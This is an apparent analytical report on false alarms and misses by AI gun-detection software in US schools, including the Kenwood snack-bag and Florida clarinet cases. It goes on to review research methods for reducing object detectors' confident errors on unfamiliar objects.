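| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
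| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police arrived 17 minutes after officials had cancelled the alert. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports the students' allegations that several officers had their guns drawn and that officers handcuffed and searched all four students. None of the students had a gun.

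According to The Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone, which the investigators thought could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. The students instead allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*, but no court has ruled on this.

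It is also unclear what in the picture set off the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security System*. The inspector general instead cited the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, which held an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers". ABC 17 News reported that the student said he held the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

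All three explanations involve the hand, but none seems to rest on a controlled test. Omnilert could test them by removing the bag, the extended finger or the glare from copies of the frame and checking which change lowers the model's score.

The inspector general also found that the software showed no racial bias. The four students are Black, and the first student's grandfather still believes that race played a part. According to the Banner, the reason for the finding is that the software analyzes only objects, not a person's race or gender. That is weak evidence, because a model that does not receive race as an input can still make more errors for some groups than others, for example if dark objects stand out less against dark skin. A proper check would compare false-alarm rates between groups.

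The district retrained administrators and police the following month. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and have staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. These measures may prevent another mix-up over a cancelled alert but do not make the detector less likely to mistake a snack bag for a gun.

### A clarinet in Florida

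Seven weeks later, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a weapon at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Police went to look for a man in camouflage with a "suspected weapon pointed down the hallway", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms but did not find the man.

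When officers reviewed the footage, they realised the weapon was a clarinet. News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025) adds that the "man" was a student in camouflage who held the instrument like a shouldered rifle.

ZeroEyes also has analysts at its monitoring centre confirm each alert before they notify the school or the police, as Jacobs explains in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun*. If they followed this procedure, at least one analyst either mistook the clarinet for a gun or could not rule out that it was one.

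The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. Neither the company nor the district seems to have announced any change to the software or the review.

### A gun that the cameras did not show

In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a classmate and then himself. Omnilert's gun detection software was running but did not detect the gun. The company told Undark that the gunman did not brandish the weapon in view of "cameras running visual gun detection" (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026).

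That wording could mean either that no camera had the gun in view, or that one did but the school had not enabled gun detection on it. Omnilert has since advised schools to enable detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. Schools often cover only some of their cameras, and they pay $100 to $300 a year for each, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). If Omnilert's account is right, the detector never received a picture of the gun, so a more robust model would not have helped.

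A student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert in May 2026, arguing that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit its software. No court has established this either.

Better coverage might not have prevented the shooting. The gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds, while officials at Kenwood needed one to two minutes to review an alert. Detection could have helped most if he had carried the gun openly for some time before he fired.

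### Why almost every alarm is false

A detector that is right on nearly every frame can still produce almost nothing but false alarms, because there are so many frames and so few guns. Suppose a school district has 7,000 cameras, roughly the number that Baltimore County gives for its own system, and that:

- the software checks one frame per second from each camera, ten hours a day, 180 days a year;
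- it raises one false alarm per million frames;
- a real gun appears in view four times a year, and the software detects it every time.

The cameras produce 252 million frames a day, so the district gets 252 false alarms a day, or 45,360 a year, along with four real ones. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

P(gun | alarm) = 4 / (4 + 45,360) ≈ 0.00009

That is about one in 11,000. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could make only one false alarm in about 11 billion frames.

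Suppose reviewers dismiss 96% of the false alarms and none of the real ones. About 1,814 false alarms a year remain, or ten a day, and 0.2% of the remaining alarms are real.

These results are close to the figures known for Baltimore County. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At these rates, of every 2,500 flagged objects, about 100 would reach the district and fewer than one would require notifying the police. *Newsweek* used an AI assistant to produce Matthews's article, but The Banner also reports the figure of under 1%. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day.

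The match shows that these figures are compatible with a detector that makes very few errors per frame. It does not show that Omnilert's true rate is one false alarm per million frames, because that rate and the number of guns are assumptions, and different values could give similar results.

According to the lawsuit, more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives. As Matthews points out, the inspector general's figures don't necessarily mean that the software misidentified a gun 99% of the time, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that labels a replica pistol as a gun has arguably worked correctly, even if the alert doesn't require a call to the police.

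The alleged 90% score also means less when guns are rare. Suppose a company tests its model on images of hand-held objects, half of which are guns, and finds that nine out of ten objects with that score really are guns. If only one in 10,000 hand-held objects in front of the school's cameras is a gun, an object with the same score has about a 0.09% chance of being one. A reviewer who reads "90%" as the chance that a student is armed would overestimate that chance a thousandfold.

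### Human review

Omnilert's main defence is that its software only flags possible threats for people to review. The company told CBS News, for *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun*, that the system "operated as designed" at Kenwood by doing this. The district's superintendent at the time made the same argument. In its statement on the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised for what the students had gone through and said it forwards anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome.

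Having a person review a detector's alerts is reasonable in principle. The Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, found that no weapon detector used or considered by the state's school systems is completely accurate, and that a person must therefore verify every alert. But this design depends on the reviewers to stop false alarms.

In both false alarms, the first review failed to stop the error. Omnilert's staff forwarded the Kenwood image "within seconds", and the company says it closely resembled a gun. ZeroEyes' analysts presumably confirmed the clarinet as a gun. Vendor review can still be useful, since Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of flagged objects, which never reached a school and so could not become news. That figure doesn't show how many real guns, if any, they dismissed.

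The second review at Kenwood caught the error, and three officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes. However, the principal could still act on the cancelled alert. The responding officers could also have caught the error, because according to the lawsuit they had the picture of the student but did not review it before they drew their guns.

Sending an alert to many people makes it less likely that everyone misses a real gun, but it lets more people act on a false alarm. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. In the example above, reviewers at the vendor let through about 1,800 false alarms a year. If 15 people received each of them, and each person had a one-in-10,000 chance of calling the police after a cancellation, the district would have about 2.7 mistaken police responses a year. Requiring the safety office to approve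 every call would reduce this number but could delay the response to a real gun.

Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The software could help enforce this, for example by showing a cancellation notice instead of the original image when someone opens the link. The inspector general's finding about enlarged images suggests that the display, as well as human error, contributed to the failure at Kenwood.

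### What incident records leave out

Collections of AI incidents cannot show how often detectors fail. The OECD's collection gathers incidents automatically from news reports, according to the AI Incident Database, which logs the clarinet case. An alert that officials cancel without further trouble rarely makes the news. Baltimore County's system sent thousands of alerts in two years, most of which involved no weapon, but the public knows about Kenwood because police drew their guns on teenagers.

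Missed guns are even harder to count than false alarms, which leave an alert. If a student carries a gun past a camera unnoticed and never uses it, there is no record of the miss. The published cases may therefore make false alarms look more common, relative to misses, than they are.

Successes are just as hard to assess. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI detection system in one district identified six real firearms. Judging this result requires knowing how many guns the system missed and how many false alarms it raised. Baltimore County's schools and police gave a county councilman examples in which Omnilert had helped "prevent bad outcomes", but the public statement does not describe them. According to Jacobs, officials in Seminole County, where the clarinet alarm occurred, declined to say whether ZeroEyes had ever stopped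 a real threat.

The law requires some of the secrecy. The Maryland Center for School Safety surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems, four of which use AI to search camera video for weapons. State law protects the information the center collected about individual schools, so its published reports omit that information.

Short summaries can also misidentify which part of a system failed. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025), an entry written partly by AI, attributes the lockdown to software that "automatically triggered" it. If ZeroEyes' analysts confirmed the alert first, as the company's procedure requires, the lockdown was not automatic. A researcher who counted such entries as detector errors would overlook the role of human reviewers.

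Even for Kenwood, which has an official investigation, basic numbers differ. The district reports more than 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general reports 9,500. They may have counted different sets of cameras, but the difference changes any estimate of false alarms per camera.

### How the cases compare with test sets

The clarinet error most closely resembles those in curated test sets. To a detector whose only classes are firearms, a clarinet is an unknown object that looks like a known class, as with the zebra labelled "horse" in open-set tests. The clarinet was also an ordinary object in an unaltered picture, and officers recognised it from the footage.

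The analysts probably did not recognise the clarinet, and the student's pose and clothing may have misled them. It is unclear whether the pose and clothing also affected the detector. ZeroEyes could test this with pictures of the same clarinet, first held in the same way by a student in a band uniform, then held in the normal playing position.

The snack bag is a weaker match for NAO's criteria. If the alleged 90% is the detector's confidence score, the detection would exceed NAO's 0.8 threshold for a hard false positive. But investigators could see only an unidentified item in a hand, and Omnilert's reviewers and the district's officials reached different conclusions about it. The image might well have failed NAO's checks for blurry and partly hidden objects.

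Small, unclear objects are more typical of field recordings such as CODA, but CODA's main measure is recall, which does not reflect false alarms like the one at Kenwood.

If the gun in the Nashville case was indeed out of view, none of these test sets includes a comparable failure, because photographs can only be used to test detection of objects that the camera captured. To include such failures, a test would have to cover the whole building, for example by having someone carry a replica gun along different routes and recording where the first alert occurs.

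Baltimore County may already have the material for a better test set than any available to researchers. Each cancelled alert includes a confident detection and a person's judgment of it, and the images come from the cameras the detector uses. Like the photographs in NAO, these images would be biased against the model that selected them, but researchers could also calculate how often the errors occur from the number of cameras and hours of operation. Publishing the images would be difficult because US student privacy law restricts the disclosure of footage that a school keeps about a student. The district or Omnilert could still publish the number of cancelled alerts, broken down by what the object turned out to be.

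## Training experiments meant to reduce the failures

The developer of a school's gun detector could retrain it on images from cancelled alerts, such as the one of the snack bag, with the objects marked as background. Researchers have tested this kind of training on examples the detector should reject, mainly to reduce errors on unknown objects. To help detectors with known objects that look unfamiliar, they have altered the training images or started from models pre-trained on far more images.

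### Altered training images

Data augmentation means altering training images while keeping their labels usable. Mao and colleagues tested several detectors trained this way, using COCO-O, their set of drawings, tattoos, handmade objects and bad-weather photographs.

Style transfer gave the largest gain. It repaints the training photographs in other styles, so a dog keeps its outline and position but takes on new colours and textures. This should make the detector rely less on colour and texture. Det-AdvProp instead uses adversarial perturbations. For each photograph, it computes a faint pattern that increases the detector's error, then trains the detector on both the clean and altered versions. The two versions produce features with different averages and spreads, so the network normalises them separately.

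RobustDet also trains on crafted perturbations, but does so to resist an attacker. Its filters change depending on whether an image seems to contain an attack.

| Detector | Training | COCO | COCO-O | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | standard | 37.4 | 16.4 | 44% |
| | style transfer | about 36.5 | 20.4 | 56% |
| EfficientDet-D1 | standard | 40.2 | 22.0 | 55% |
| | Det-AdvProp | 40.8 | 22.9 | 56% |
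| EfficientDet-D5 | standard | 51.2 | 28.5 | 56% |
| | Det-AdvProp | 52.2 | 30.8 | 59% |
| SSD | standard | 42.0 | 18.7 | 45% |
| | RobustDet | 31.0 | 13.7 | 44% |

The COCO score for style transfer is approximate because the published figures are inconsistent. Mao and colleagues report a loss of 0.7 points, which would leave 36.7, but their effective robustness of +4.12 implies a COCO score of about 36.2. Either loss is small next to a gain of 4 points on COCO-O. However, the styles in such experiments usually come from paintings, which are one of COCO-O's six domains, so some of the gain may come from training on similar pictures. The published result is an average, so it doesn't show how much style transfer helps in other domains, such as weather and tattoos.

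Det-AdvProp improved scores on both COCO and COCO-O, while RobustDet lowered both. RobustDet kept almost the same share of its COCO score on COCO-O as the standard SSD did, so the defence seems to have made the detector less accurate in general, not specifically on unfamiliar pictures. Mao and colleagues instead conclude that detectors trained to resist attacks generalise poorly to COCO-O. The SSD scores in this comparison are higher than the 29.5 on COCO and 13.6 on COCO-O that the same paper lists for an SSD elsewhere, so they may come from a single, lenient IoU threshold.

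Mao and colleagues compared ordinary augmentations by retraining a small detector, YOLOX-S, with one augmentation left out each time. All of them helped. MixUp, which blends two training images and keeps the boxes of both, helped most, and removing it lowered the COCO-O score from 19.8 to 17.7. Random colour changes added only 0.3 points, which fits the finding of Burgert and colleagues that classifiers lose little accuracy without colour. Longer training did not consistently improve robustness.

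These methods give a detector more training in recognising dogs in unusual forms, but none in leaving a shark unlabelled. COCO-O does not test whether a detector can do the latter.

### Artificial outliers in feature space

Ordinary training does little to limit a detector's confidence on objects unlike any it has seen. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, give the example of a detector trained on street scenes that labeled a moose with high confidence. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), trains the detector on artificial examples of unknown objects.

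Generating convincing pictures of unknown objects is difficult, so VOS generates only features, the list of numbers from which the head computes its class scores. During training, it repeats these steps:

1. It stores the features of recent training objects, with a separate queue for each class. From these it computes a mean μ_k for each class k and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary. Each class is then modelled as a Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre.
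2. It draws random feature vectors from each cloud and keeps only those in regions of very low density. If one feature of airplanes averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 1, most draws would fall between 8 and 12, and VOS might keep a 6.5 or a 13.5.
3. It passes these virtual outliers through the last layer of the head to obtain a logit f_k for each class, and does the same for real training objects.
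4. It computes the energy of each outlier and each real object, and adjusts the detector so that the outliers have high energy and the real objects low energy.

The energy is a weighted version of the one used by OOD filters:

E = −log Σ w_k × exp(f_k)

The sum runs over all classes, and the detector learns the weights w_k, which help when some classes are much more common than others. The additional loss is:

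L_uncertainty = mean over outliers of [−log σ(φ(E))] + mean over real objects of [−log(1 − σ(φ(E)))]

Here φ is a small learned network and σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), which converts any number into a probability. The first term is small when the outliers have a high probability of being unknown, and the second term is small when the real objects have a low probability of being unknown. VOS multiplies this loss by a constant and adds it to the usual losses for labels and boxes.

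VOS is meant to widen gaps like the one in the earlier energy score example, where the airplane had an energy of −8 and the shark −3. When the detector is in use, 1 − σ(φ(E)) is the estimated probability that a detection shows a known class. VOS therefore produces an OOD filter, but the detector learns it during training.

The table gives FPR95, where lower is better. All rows use a ResNet-50 backbone. The method in the second row trains on outlier images from a generative network, and CSI is an earlier training method.

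| Method | VOC classes, COCO photographs | VOC classes, OpenImages | BDD100K classes, COCO photographs | BDD100K classes, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, standard training | 56.9% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| Generated outlier images | 60.9% | 60.0% | 57.0% | 50.6% |
| CSI | 59.9% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 37.1% |
| VOS | 47.5% | 51.3% | 44.3% | 35.5% |

VOS did not measurably reduce detection accuracy on known classes. Its mAP was 48.9 on VOC and 31.3 on BDD100K, compared with 48.7 and 31.2 after standard training. It beat the plain energy score by 7 to 19 percentage points. But its lead over CSI on the BDD100K classes was only 2.8 and 1.5 points, about the size of the variation between VOS's three training runs. The absolute values are also unreliable because the benchmark contains hidden objects from known classes.

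VOS assumes that the features of unknown objects lie at the edges of the known classes' feature clouds or beyond them. If a shark's features fall near the centre of the airplane cloud, VOS has no basis for rejecting it. Many of the objects that cause confident errors, such as those in Natural Adversarial Objects (NAO), may well be of this kind.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) presents VOS and two later methods. Dream-OOD generates outlier images, as earlier methods did, but uses a diffusion model. SIREN shapes a detector's features during training so that unknown objects are easier to separate.

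### Near misses marked as background

Wu and colleagues train on pictures of real objects that resemble the known classes. They listed look-alike categories for each known class, using suggestions from a language model, and selected about 2,000 photographs of them from Caltech-256, an existing image collection. The dataset consists of ordinary photographs, although they call it synthesised. They used an open-vocabulary detector to screen out pictures that contained known classes.

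They then trained finished detectors for another 20 passes through the original data plus the new photographs, treating everything in the new photographs as background. The classification loss is:

L = L(original data) + λ × L(near misses)

The constant λ sets how much the near misses count. This step needs no bounding-box labels on the new photographs, because any detection in them is an error.

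Wu and colleagues tested the detectors by counting false detections in the two photograph sets they had built as a new benchmark. The table combines the counts from both sets, and the filter uses k-nearest-neighbours.

| Detector and known classes | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, VOC | 1,386 | 617 (−55%) | 457 (−67%) | 194 (−86%) |
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 (−46%) | 218 (−84%) | 127 (−91%) |
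| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 (−47%) | 1,797 (−48%) | 963 (−72%) |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 (−50%) | 636 (−85%) | 374 (−91%) |
| RT-DETR, VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 (−32%) | 1,930 (−51%) | 856 (−78%) |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 (−39%) | 1,393 (−68%) | 765 (−82%) |

The paper's headline reductions of 72% to 91% all include the filter. Fine-tuning alone removed 48% to 85% of the false detections. In every case this was more than the filter removed alone, though only barely for Faster R-CNN on VOC. The percentages don't show how widely the detectors differed in their number of false detections. After both fine-tuning and filtering, the VOC-trained Faster R-CNN still made 963, about 70% as many as the untreated YOLOv10.

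These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Wu and colleagues tracked false detections on the test photographs during fine-tuning and seem to have chosen which version of YOLOv10 to report partly from those results.

Training on near misses can help even when they are not very similar to the known classes. In a smaller experiment on BDD100K, Wu and colleagues ranked candidate categories by how similar their names were to the known classes. Fine-tuning on the most similar categories cut false detections on similar objects from 770 to 143, and fine-tuning on the least similar ones cut them to 226. Accuracy on known classes fell from an mAP of 26.3 (out of 100) to 24.6 with the most similar categories and 25.2 with the least similar ones.

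### The cost on known classes

Fine-tuning lowered YOLOv10's mAP by about 1 point, which on BDD100K is roughly 4% of its starting score of about 26. Wu and colleagues found little change in mAP or recall on small and heavily hidden objects, but the detector was already so poor at these (2.8 mAP for small objects) that its scores could not have fallen much. The filter's 5% rejection rate on ordinary photographs is in addition to the loss from fine-tuning.

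For Faster R-CNN, they also changed box selection so that the detector discards a box if "background" scores higher than every known class. The usual procedure ignores the background score to avoid losing known objects, and the new rule removes some correct boxes. Recall fell from 69.7% to 64.6% on VOC and from 71.6% to 63.9% on BDD100K, while precision rose by about 15 percentage points on both and mAP fell by about 1 point.

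The selection rule, not fine-tuning, causes this loss of recall. If the table's counts for the original Faster R-CNN were made before the rule was applied, the rule also causes part of the reduction in false detections.

### Errors that fine-tuning can and cannot remove

Developers can also use the method to correct one known error. Detectors trained on BDD100K often label horses "pedestrian". Fine-tuning on 100 photographs of horses reduced these errors in a test from more than 1,000 to about 300. In a further test, fine-tuning on 64 photographs removed more than 60% of the false detections and 200 photographs removed more than 80%, but adding more helped little. A gun detector's developer could plausibly do the same with a few hundred photographs of musical instruments, although this would not prevent errors on unrelated objects such as umbrellas.

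Some errors remained even after fine-tuning and filtering. Wu and colleagues attribute them to three causes:

- Some objects closely resemble a known class, such as a white tiger cub labelled "cat".
- Some appear in a typical setting for a known class, such as a monkey on grass labelled "bird" and an offshore drilling platform labelled "boat".
- Some share only a rough outline with a known class, such as a plant labelled "bird" and a bear sculpture in clothes labelled "person".

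The monkey example suggests that surroundings contribute more to false detections than Lau and colleagues concluded from NAO. Wu and colleagues also mapped where YOLOv10's features were strongest and found that many false "bird" detections had strong features on green vegetation. After fine-tuning, the strongest features lay more on the objects themselves. This evidence is only suggestive, because such maps don't show what the detector would do without the vegetation. Moving the monkey from the grass to a pavement would be a better test.

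### When a wrong label is better than no box

Removing the false detection of a horse as a "pedestrian" may not be an improvement for a car, though it clearly is for a service that tags holiday photographs. The label is wrong, but the box is in the right place, so the car would probably brake for the horse. Fine-tuning removes most of these boxes, and the car's software may then receive no sign that anything is in the road.

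VOS and other OOD filters avoid this problem because they keep the box and change only its label. Fine-tuning on near misses reduces the number of boxes they have to relabel.

The measure of success does not capture the loss. Wu and colleagues count every detection on an unknown object as an error, so a detector that detected no horses would get a perfect result, and its mAP on known classes would not show the problem either. In the tests by Montoya and colleagues, Faster R-CNN already drew no matching box on about 60% of the unknown objects that resembled known classes. If fine-tuning removed half of the remaining boxes, that share would rise to 80%.

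A developer could instead train the detector to box near misses and label them "unknown". Someone would have to draw those boxes, which isn't necessary when whole photographs are marked as background. The detector might also label known objects "unknown", as OpenDet appeared to do. Lidar could register the horse without any label, so the same fine-tuning would be less risky in a car with lidar than in one that relies on cameras alone.

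### Larger pre-training

Mao and colleagues tested the effect of pre-training by training the same Faster R-CNN model, with a ResNet-50 backbone, on COCO from different initial weights.

| Pre-training | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 16.1 | −0.65 |
| Standard ImageNet | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.41 |
| Standard ImageNet, improved training recipe | 40.8 | 19.0 | +0.59 |
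| Standard ImageNet without labels (SwAV) | 38.6 | 15.5 | −1.90 |
| Larger ImageNet | 38.9 | 18.7 | +1.20 |
| Standard ImageNet, then whole detector on Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | +0.32 |

Both more data and a better training recipe on the same data helped. Pre-training doesn't always improve robustness, since SwAV pre-training raised the COCO score but lowered the COCO-O score. Pre-training on Objects365, a large detection dataset, gave the best scores on both tests, but the larger ImageNet gave higher effective robustness.

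The gains were much greater with very large models. GLIP-L, an open-vocabulary detector trained on images paired with text, ranked 25th of 53 detectors on COCO, with 51.4 mAP, but third on COCO-O, with 48.0. ViTDet-H, the most robust detector trained without additional data, scored 58.7 on COCO but about 34 on COCO-O.

Learning from text may not be essential for robustness. Three of the detectors used the same backbone design, Swin-B, and scored between 49.5 and 52.2 on COCO. The one trained without additional data scored 25.5 on COCO-O. DiffusionDet, which had additional data, scored 34.2, and FIBER-B, which learned from images and text, scored 33.7. The three also differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough.

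Effective robustness has continued to rise, from 28.9 for EVA, the best model in 2023, to 36.7 for the DINOv3 detector that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026.

### Did the training data contain the test?

The concern that the training data of large models included such pictures has two versions, which call for different evidence.

One possibility is that the training data contained the images in COCO-O. DINOv3's backbone learned from images without labels, so it could not have memorised the correct boxes, though it might have learned unusually good features for those pictures. A model trained on captions could also have learned which objects the pictures show. If the developer gives them access, testers could search the training data for near-duplicates of COCO-O images and rescore the detector without those images. They could also test the detector on drawings made after the model was trained.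 Mao and colleagues report no such check.

The other possible explanation is that the training data contained many pictures of the same kind. In that case, the high scores would still be useful to the developer of an image search engine, but they would not show how the detector handles a kind of picture missing from the web.

Some results fit this second version. When Mao and colleagues replaced standard ImageNet with the larger one, which also consists mostly of photographs, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 25.1 to 30.1 on bad-weather photographs but only from 9.8 to 9.9 on sketches. The DINOv3 detector's weaker results on COCO-C and COCO-P also fit. It scored 59.1 on COCO-P, a set with simulated real-world disturbances, 7 points lower than on COCO-O. These results aren't conclusive, because sketches may be harder to improve on and corruption can destroy information that no detector could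 recover.

Mao and colleagues argue that researchers should work on better methods instead of relying on more data. This is sound advice for comparing methods, since a fair test requires training the new and old detectors on the same data. Someone choosing a detector for a product has less reason to care why it works, as long as the test pictures resemble the ones it will process in use.

### Open-vocabulary detectors and absent objects

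Users can add "shark" to an open-vocabulary detector's list of classes, but this helps only if they expect sharks. If the list contains "airplane" but not "shark", the detector should return nothing for a shark, but current evidence suggests that such models are often bad at this.

*Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) reports that Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, returned many boxes when the named object was not in the image. The high-confidence boxes were often large, and in many cases one of the highest-scoring boxes covered the entire image. Discarding very large boxes would remove some of these errors, but it would also remove correct boxes around close-up objects. One likely cause of the errors is that such models learn largely from text that describes the picture, so the named object is usually there.

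*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports the same weakness. Grounding DINO worked well when the object was known to be present, but otherwise tended to produce false positives. For images that required several class names at once, the researchers switched to OWLv2, another open-vocabulary detector, and accepted that it would miss more objects.

OWLv2 misses some familiar kinds of object when they look unusual. Augustin and colleagues checked its detections while searching for errors in vision-language models, and found that it had failed to recognise comic and plush mice as "mouse" and coloured eggs as "egg". It also missed some pots and taps in plain view.

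SAM 3 addresses the problem directly by separately estimating whether the named object is present. However, the estimate scores lower on driving scenes and head-camera video, which shows that it is still unreliable outside ordinary photographs.

### The nearest test to Natural Adversarial Objects

Nobody seems to have published NAO results for any of these training methods. The closest substitute is COCO-FP, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, built from ImageNet photographs that contain no COCO object. They selected photographs in which their source model, Co-DETR, drew at least one box with a confidence above 0.3, a much lower threshold than NAO's 0.8. After checking these by hand, they kept 3,772 from 50 categories. One category is the dugong, a marine mammal that detectors tend to label "bear".

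Liu and colleagues add these photographs to COCO's validation set and score detectors on the combined set. Unlike NAO, this test keeps the known objects the same as in COCO, so any drop in the score must come from false detections in the added photographs.

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the average precision of YOLOv9-E fell from 72.8 to 65.7. RT-DETR lost 7.8 points, but Cascade R-CNN lost only 2.9 and DINO 2.8. These losses are far smaller than those on NAO, partly because the combined set still contains all of COCO's objects. The losses also show that detectors with high COCO scores can differ considerably in how often they make confident errors.

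Open-vocabulary detectors also did worse on COCO-FP. Liu and colleagues then added the names of the 50 new categories to the models' list of labels, so that the models could correctly label objects such as dugongs. YOLO-World-X's score stayed about the same, and Grounding DINO-B's fell considerably. The longer list also gave the models more wrong labels to choose from, which may explain why it did not help.

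Fine-tuning on near misses is an obvious method to test on NAO or COCO-FP, and it would probably raise the scores on both. The experiment would also have to count how many of the sharks and dugongs the detector still draws a box around, whatever the label, because neither score measures this.
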